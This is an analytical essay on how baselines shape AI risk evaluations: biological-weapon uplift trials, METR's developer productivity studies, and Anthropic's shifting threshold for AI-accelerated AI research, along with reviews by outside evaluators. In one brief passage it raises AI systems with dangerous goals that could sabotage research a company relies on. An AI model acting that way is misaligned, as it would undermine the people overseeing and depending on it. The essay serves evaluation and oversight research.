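Anthropic used a limit of 2.8 times in the trial behind its May 2025 safeguards. According to the system card, the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

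The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic calculated as uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times and significantly higher from 5 times. Opus 4 was below the lower limit and every plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger protection. Biodefence experts had also found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

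The result depended heavily on the control group. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have reached 2.8 times its score, and a 2.5-point difference could easily arise by chance in a group of eight to ten. No model could have reached the upper limit of five times the control group's score, because that would have been 125%.

A rolling baseline would have made Opus 4 look much less worrying. The Opus 4 group scored only 1.5 times as much as the Sonnet 4 group, well below 2.8. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic had also tested, showed an uplift of 1.53 times compared with the internet after Deloitte updated its marking scheme. If the control groups in the two rounds were comparable, Opus 4's uplift over Sonnet 3.7 was about 1.65 times, also well below 2.8.

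Anthropic's stated baseline was the tools of 2023, which include early chatbots, but the control group had no chatbots. The mismatch may not have mattered much for this task. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites a similar experiment from 2023 that found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with only the internet.

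The same article justifies the internet-only group by calling the internet the "most easily accessible alternative" to an AI model. Taken literally, that phrase describes a rolling baseline, because for many people the most easily accessible alternative to a new chatbot is now an older one.

### From written plans to laboratory work

A good written plan doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work and found no sign of uplift, partly because everyone did well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic then helped fund a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

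Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Seventy-six volunteers had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

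The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) achieved. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

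Both trials included Opus 4 and used an internet-only control group, but Anthropic found an uplift of 2.53 times and Hong and colleagues found about 1.4 times. The figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic scored written plans, while Hong and colleagues counted successes at the lab bench. They still show that results depend on the task as well as the baseline.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group to succeed, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that mid-2025 models gave no help with the whole sequence, and it can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

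GPT-5 became available to the AI group partway through the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, while the control group's tools stayed the same.

### Trials with 2026 models

Few developers have published trials like these. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, compared seven AI developers in July 2025. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It did not count OpenAI's early study with 100 participants.

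In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that used both kinds of baseline. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten also had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview.

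Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, 35% fewer than the 6.6 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than the internet-only group's, but only as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. An unofficial wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, gives the internet-only average as 11.6. If that figure is right, the Mythos Preview protocols had 63% fewer critical failures than the internet-only group's.

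The measured improvement also depended on which earlier model was the baseline. People using the new model averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than those using Opus 4.6, but only 1.3 fewer than those who had used Claude Opus 4.5 in a previous trial. That earlier group had averaged 5.6, one fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three, which may explain some of the gap.

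Anthropic judged whether the result was notable against a benchmark it had set, fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, rather than by either comparison. Mythos Preview missed the benchmark by a wide margin. A benchmark like this needs no control group, so rivals' releases can't change it, but it doesn't show how much of a good result is due to the model.

Anthropic's later tests relied less on control groups. In June 2026, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the baseline considerably.

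In another exercise with Mythos 5, pairs made up of a biologist and an AI specialist spent 16 hours designing a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. No group worked without the model, so the baseline is the opinion of expert graders, who estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The highest estimate was more than twice the lowest, and the average was 72.5 days. With eight-hour days, that average is about 36 times as long as the pairs took. If the graders meant one person working alone, it is about 18 times the pair's combined hours of labour.

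In September 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, again without a control group. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In a rolling comparison, biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no more helpful than Mythos 5.

Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its risk assessment. This makes some sense for known weapons, since Anthropic already gives its most capable models the stronger protections. The downside is greater for novel weapons, because Anthropic still has to judge whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, and without a control group that judgement depends mostly on experts' impressions.

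### OpenAI's comparison with open models

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss used a rolling baseline and no volunteers. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, then compared it on biology tests with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release, the researchers gave more weight to the change relative to existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

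The retrained gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols. On long written answers about biological threats, its score was not clearly different from those of its three rivals. It clearly beat all three on a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI built for the study. These results contributed to the conclusion that any added biological risk was small.

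The rival models in the gpt-oss comparison had not been retrained, so the comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That makes the baseline too low and the added risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that the increase was small.

The baseline also moved while the study was under way. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran separate tests and found the retrained gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished. Had they been included, gpt-oss might have had a smaller lead or none.

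A fixed baseline would have tested whether a novice with gpt-oss could do meaningfully more than a novice with the tools of 2021. That comparison would include everything DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen had already made possible, so it could show a large increase even if gpt-oss added almost nothing beyond those models.

OpenAI addressed this question only indirectly, by comparing a retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already placed below the High threshold using its 2021 baseline. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest, so OpenAI inferred that gpt-oss was below High too. The inference depends on the earlier judgement about o3 being correct, and it works only for models weaker than one OpenAI has already cleared.

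Wallace and colleagues advised developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well as the rolling comparison, because many small advances could together make open models dangerous.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

In 2021, a researcher who wanted a control group without AI could give people a web browser. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so Hong and colleagues had to block these answers and AI companies' websites on the laptops they supplied and on the laboratory's network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let volunteers read online forums but not post. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

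More cheating would lower the measured uplift. In the invented example, if 10% of the internet-only group secretly used the previous model, the group's success rate would rise from 25% to 28%, and the new model's uplift would fall from 2.4 to 2.1 times. If 30% did so, it would fall to about 1.8 times. The trial would shift from a fixed baseline towards a rolling one without the organisers choosing it.

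People may also refuse to join a group that can't use AI. This didn't happen in the laboratory trial, where 64 people in each group met the attendance requirement. But those volunteers were novices earning an hourly wage for unfamiliar work, while professionals who use AI every day have more to give up, as METR found with software developers.

METR's first experiment ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks.

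For the returning developers, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) said that these figures were an unreliable guide to the real effect, and gave several reasons for changing the experiment:

- More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.
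- Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put people off.
- Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't say accurately how long each task had taken.

Some developers also didn't finish tasks that METR had assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

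Most of these problems cause experiments to underestimate the benefit of AI. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 10% less time with AI and the other half, equally long, take 50% less. AI then saves 30% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the first kind of task, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. In a safety test, the same error would make a model look less powerful than it is.

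In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first experiment described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown found in that experiment may therefore be somewhat overstated, although METR treated held-back tasks as a serious problem only in the second experiment.

Correcting for the missing work requires guesses about it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from March 2026, raised the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to about 20% using assumptions that deliberately leaned high. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models do speed developers up materially, but that the randomized method is "now unreliable" for measuring the size of the speedup.

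### Ways to replace a lost control group

One remedy is to keep old results. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic collected answers to 33 biological weapons questions from novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with PhDs. It could then compare each new Claude model with the same people's answers. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, below the threshold of more than 80%, or at least 27 questions.

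Stored answers can't benefit from newer AI, and reusing them costs little, but the comparison works only if everything else stays the same. Human graders may mark a new model's answers differently from the old ones, which is why Anthropic considered this test unreliable. When Deloitte changed its marking scheme for the planning trial, it had to recalculate Sonnet 3.7's uplift to keep the results comparable. Developers also can't use old answers for new tests, which they need when the existing ones become too easy for models.

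Old results may also combine scores from people who had different tools. To test models on designing genetic sequences, Anthropic compares them with 57 specialists whom the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018. The earliest specialists can't have had a modern chatbot, but the later ones might have.

Restricting the control group's tools, as Hong and colleagues did, gives the cleanest comparison because everyone does the same task at the same time. This design needs supervised rooms, supplied devices and people willing to go without AI, for weeks if the task is long. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks so that developers can't hold any back. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would stop them from choosing between tasks but might lead even more people to refuse to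 join.

For a 2023 baseline, organisers could give the control group an open-weight model released that year, which is still available. This would match a baseline like Anthropic's better than a plain internet search, and volunteers might object less than if they had to give up AI entirely. Organisers could not reproduce access to the best closed models of 2023 unless the developers still offered them.

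The cheapest way to estimate what people could do without AI is to ask experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts give a most likely value and a range for each part of the risk without AI. They follow a structured process adapted from the Delphi method, in which they see one another's estimates and can revise their own. A simulation then combines the ranges, so the final figure reflects the uncertainty in the baseline. The method works for attacks that no ethical trial could stage, and it doesn't require recruiting people willing to work without AI.

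Experts can be badly wrong about the baseline, though. The forecasters consulted for the laboratory trial expected 12% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. If Hong and colleagues had used that forecast in place of a control group, they would have compared it with the AI group's 5.2% and concluded that AI more than halved people's chances of success.

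## How did the baseline affect the threshold for automated AI research?

Nobody can run an uplift trial on a whole company, so Anthropic judges how much AI is speeding up its research by comparing rates of progress. The baseline is one of these rates, such as how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, or how fast it would be improving now without help from AI. Anthropic changed this baseline twice between February and July 2026. In November it announced that it had met the threshold, one day after concluding that its newest model had not met it.

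### Why research speed has its own threshold

If AI greatly sped up AI research, other dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, could also develop very quickly. In principle the threshold covers any field where rapid progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess.

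Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. The company admitted that ruling this level out was getting harder and depended more on subjective judgement than it would like.

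Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 and replaced both levels with a single test. A model would cross the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This was a fixed baseline, covering years when AI contributed little to AI research, but it was unclear what kind of progress counted.

### Doubling progress or doubling productivity

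Some readers couldn't tell whether AI had to double the growth of AI capabilities or double the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. It described the change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy, though the two readings differ substantially.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient. Together these gains are worth 3 × 3, or 9 times as much computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times as much, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year.

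If computing power still only triples in that year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81 times (3 × 27). That is three normal years of progress in algorithms (3 × 3 × 3), so AI has to triple the pace of that progress to double the overall pace.

Tripling the pace of algorithmic work takes much more than tripling researchers' output, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The pace of algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers about four to nine times as productive to double the pace of overall progress. Keeping up that pace would take ever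 larger productivity gains as researchers used up the easier ideas, and Cotra guesses that researchers would now need to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

In the same model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would run about 1.4 times as fast, and efficiency would grow 4.7-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. Multiplied by the 3-fold growth in computing power, that is a 14-fold gain, equivalent to about 1.2 normal years of progress. A company that interpreted the threshold as a doubling of productivity would therefore cross it long before progress doubled.

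The equal split between computing power and algorithms is only an example. If a normal 9-fold year combined a 1.5-fold gain from computing power with a 6-fold gain from algorithms, an 81-fold year would need a 54-fold gain from algorithms. That is about 2.2 normal years of algorithmic progress instead of three, so AI would not have to speed up the research as much. An evaluator who overestimated the growth in computing power would attribute to it some gains that came from better algorithms.

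### From a past period to a world without AI

Version 3.1 also changed the baseline and gave two ways to meet the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was a "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at double the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". The doubling also had to be plausibly due in large part to automated research, in a way that could lead to further acceleration.

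The new baseline replaced the dates 2018 and 2024 with the present as it would be without AI's help, like the control group in an uplift trial. This separates AI's effect from the effects of hiring more people or buying more chips. Unlike a control group, this baseline can't be observed, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, kept the comparison with a world without AI and added a comparison with past progress. To meet the threshold, progress now has to be at least twice as fast as both the expected rate without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate observed without it. Anthropic defines "extended" as lasting at least three model generations, so one unusually good release can't determine the historical rate.

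### When AI only keeps progress steady

Anthropic added the second comparison to cover the case where AI offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress was 9-fold a year before AI helped with research. Ideas then become harder to find, and progress without AI would slow to 3-fold a year. AI makes up the difference, so progress stays at 9-fold.

Suppose AI progress stays at 9-fold a year but would be 3-fold a year without AI. The ratio is 1 when measured against the past rate and 2 when measured against the rate without AI, because a 9-fold gain equals two years of 3-fold progress. Version 3.1 would treat this as a doubling, but version 3.4 would not.

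The table compares this case with three others. The fastest past pace is 1 in every row, so the actual pace is also its ratio to the fastest past pace.

| What happens | Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | Ratio to the world without AI | Doubled under 3.1? | Doubled under 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
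| Extra staff and chips double the pace, without AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | No | No |
| Staff, chips and AI all add speed | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | No | No |

In the version 3.4 changelog, Anthropic argues that if progress is constant, there may be good reason to expect it to stay constant, because whatever is slowing it down could keep cancelling out AI's contribution. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development further. It admits that this goal has been hard to turn into a usable test.

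This makes sense if the danger is the actual pace, since governments and safety researchers have to keep up with progress as it happens. It is less convincing if the slowdown might end. Suppose a chip shortage cut the pace without AI from 1 to 0.5, and AI doubled whatever the pace would otherwise be. When the shortage ended, the pace would jump from 1 to 2, although AI's contribution had not changed. A company using version 3.1 would have had a warning during the shortage.

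A company could also depend heavily on AI to do its research while the pace stays steady, which matters if the AI has dangerous goals. Anthropic partly addresses this with a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage.

Version 3.4 also made the threshold harder to meet by requiring a trend that "seems likely to lead to" greater acceleration. Version 3.1 required only a trend that "could lead to" it.

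The words "in the absence of significant AI contributions" keep the historical baseline from rolling forward. Suppose each year's pace is 1.5 times the previous year's. Measured against the previous year, the ratio would always be 1.5, and the threshold would never be met. Measured against the last year without significant AI help, the ratio would be 1.5 after one year and 2.25 after two. But Anthropic doesn't say when AI's contribution became significant. AI's help grew gradually, so evaluators have to choose the date, and a later date usually means a faster baseline and a threshold that is harder to meet.

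### What reviewers made of Anthropic's evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers of its models. The report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

That evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the level of risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More important for the baseline, METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research considerably without fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion partly because of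 its own tests of the model, and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field.

By August Anthropic was estimating the speed-up itself. Its public Risk Report reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

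Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" correctly placed the central estimate below the threshold, but didn't show readers how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had tightened the wording of that threshold a week before July 15.

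### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published a fuller assessment on November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the best summary of the figures. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

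The choice of models also affected the estimate, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

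Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, fits that. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify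 were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", but adds that Anthropic wouldn't publish the details behind this.

With the 80% figure, the two comparisons in version 3.4 can give different results. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so it has doubled compared with the past but is only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical rate to meet both conditions.

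The threshold can also be read more loosely, because Anthropic requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, which suggests that other factors may account for some of it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, paraphrases the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On that reading, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

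### How the past window changes the answer

News reports of METR's finding described the baseline differently. METR compared the past year with the 19 months before October 2025. Cotra gave the baseline as the previous twelve months, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. These baselines can be nearly equivalent in 2026, but they will differ later. If progress continues at the new pace, a comparison with the previous year will give a ratio of 1 in late 2027, while a comparison with METR's baseline period will still give 2.

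METR's measurements of time horizons show the effect of the window most clearly. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was closer to three and a half months, or roughly 10-fold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

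Progress in 2024 and 2025 was twice as fast as the long-run trend. An evaluator who used the long-run trend as the baseline would therefore find that the pace had already doubled by the end of 2025. An evaluator who used 2024 and 2025 as the baseline would find no speed-up, and time horizons would have to double every 1.75 months before the pace counted as twice as fast. If they began doubling every two months, progress would be 3.5 times as fast as the long-run trend and 1.75 times as fast as the recent one.

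Requiring more reliability doesn't remove the problem. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates a doubling time of three to four months since 2024, compared with about six and a half months in the longer trend. The recent pace is then 1.6 to 2.2 times that of the longer trend, a range that includes the threshold.

Anthropic's original 2018–2024 baseline would have been closer to the long-run trend. Measured against it, the rate of progress could have appeared to double before AI was doing much of the research, although version 3.0 still required the model itself to be able to produce the speed-up. Version 3.4 avoids this by using the "fastest extended rate" of past progress instead of the average, which makes the threshold harder to meet.

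Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar break in other data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared four measures with a single straight trend from 2023 onwards. Three of the four showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Two separate trends fitted these best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

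An evaluator who uses the earlier, non-reasoning models as the baseline will therefore find at least a doubling in any period dominated by reasoning models, whether or not AI did any of the research. METR's comparison period includes both kinds of model. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, a little over halfway through the period.

Suppose the pace was 1 in the first half of the comparison period and 2 in the second half, for an average of 1.5. If the pace is now 3, it is twice the average but only 1.5 times the pace in the second half. Version 3.4 would use the second half if it counted as "extended". Anthropic released Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.5 in those months, but its policy doesn't specify whether those are three generations or updates to fewer generations. That could determine whether the company had observed a doubling.

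Worse measurements could also hide a real speed-up. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get most of the answers right, so new models have little room to score higher, however much they have improved. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published an update on models' ability to do AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

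### Crossing the threshold on expected progress

In early November Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this judgement on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations of future models, not on observations of its current ones.

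The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, reports that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both allow this, since Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" a doubling.

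Relying on an expectation lets a company start preparing sooner. Measuring the current pace requires a run of finished models, so the result always describes the past. If research is speeding up, a company that waited for a clear doubling in the data would start late, and some preparations, such as protecting model weights against the best-equipped attackers, could take years.

The drawback is that outsiders can check even less. An expected doubling requires forecasting both how fast Anthropic will progress and how fast it would have progressed without AI. Outsiders cannot compare either figure with a test score, and Anthropic redacted METR's details of its forecasts along with much of the other evidence.

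Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models for dangerous goals, and public Risk Reports on all of this with outside review. It had launched the security projects by April. Its promises to delay development apply only to models it considers "highly capable", a category Anthropic intended this threshold to define, and only under certain conditions involving competitors. Since November 10, whether those promises bind the company has depended mainly on what it knows about its rivals.

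## Has society's adaptation made pre-AI baselines obsolete?

A pre-AI baseline such as the tools of 2021 comes from a world that has since changed. Software companies now use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, attackers use it to find flaws to exploit, and many people are used to having a chatbot. Some critics of fixed baselines conclude that a comparison with 2021 no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

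### The argument in steps

1. Defenders, institutions and habits have changed since the baseline date.
2. Nobody can restore the old world, partly because nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
3. Threats also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
4. A comparison can guide a decision only if it describes options that someone still has.
5. So a comparison with 2021 can't guide decisions about new models.

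The first three steps are claims about the world and are largely true. The conclusion also depends on the fourth step, a claim about the purpose of comparisons.

The Frontier Model Forum makes nearly all of this argument. It objects that a static standard ignores changing threats, and it doubts that developers could keep to one without industry-wide or international rules. It also expects companies to update their thresholds to reflect "broader evolutions in societal tolerance for risk". That goes further than the five steps, because it would let the amount of acceptable risk change as well as the estimate of actual risk.

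British figures on cyberattacks support the third step. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The rate then stayed at about four a week, but The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that most attacks now came from hostile governments instead of criminals. AI may have contributed to these changes, but so may international politics.

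Suppose that more hacking by foreign governments raises the yearly chance of some serious harm from 1% in 2021 to 1.8%, and AI then adds 0.3 percentage points. The total increase of 1.1 points exceeds a limit of 1 point, although AI caused only about a quarter of it.

A "2021 baseline" can mean the whole world of 2021 or today's world with only the tools of 2021, and this problem affects only the first kind. OpenAI's threshold for biology fixes only the tools, and Google's baseline leaves out only generative AI, so an evaluator using either can assume today's attackers, police and laboratory suppliers both with and without the new model. Changes unrelated to AI then affect both sides of the comparison, so evaluators don't mistake them for an effect of the model.

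### Keeping defences and capabilities apart

Defences are harder to deal with, because some of them are a response to AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Developers and regulators can act on the first two stages. Adaptation covers the other three, as in their example of criminals who use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff:

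- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company could hide its employees' contact details, or governments could make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through staff training and warnings about suspicious messages.
- Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack. The company could keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which ones are real.

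Because this definition holds AI capability constant, an analyst can change the defences in a calculation without changing the models, or the other way round. For example, better email filters are a reason to lower today's estimate of the harm from fraud, but they don't make an AI model less capable of writing a deceptive email.

Bernardi and colleagues give a practical reason to judge models relative to the best ones available. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls tied to an absolute level of capability would therefore reach more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individuals. Controls on only the most capable models may stay practical for longer, but they leave society to adapt to older capabilities. This argument is about whom regulators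 can realistically control, and older capabilities don't become harmless just because they become cheaper.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put even more weight on adaptation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the models. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a scammer, but email filters, browsers and operating systems can stop an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would measure risk by the balance between attackers and defenders in each field, instead of by attackers' abilities alone. An old baseline gives little information about that balance today.

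The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that automated tools for finding security flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders used them to make software safer. A 2021 baseline for cybersecurity therefore includes powerful automated tools, so comparing an AI model with an unaided human hacker would exaggerate what the model adds.

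### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time society has to prepare an "adaptation buffer". The most advanced models show what bad actors will soon be able to do, and defenders can prepare before models with the same abilities become cheap and widely available. Toner argues that trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading would be ineffective and invasive, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

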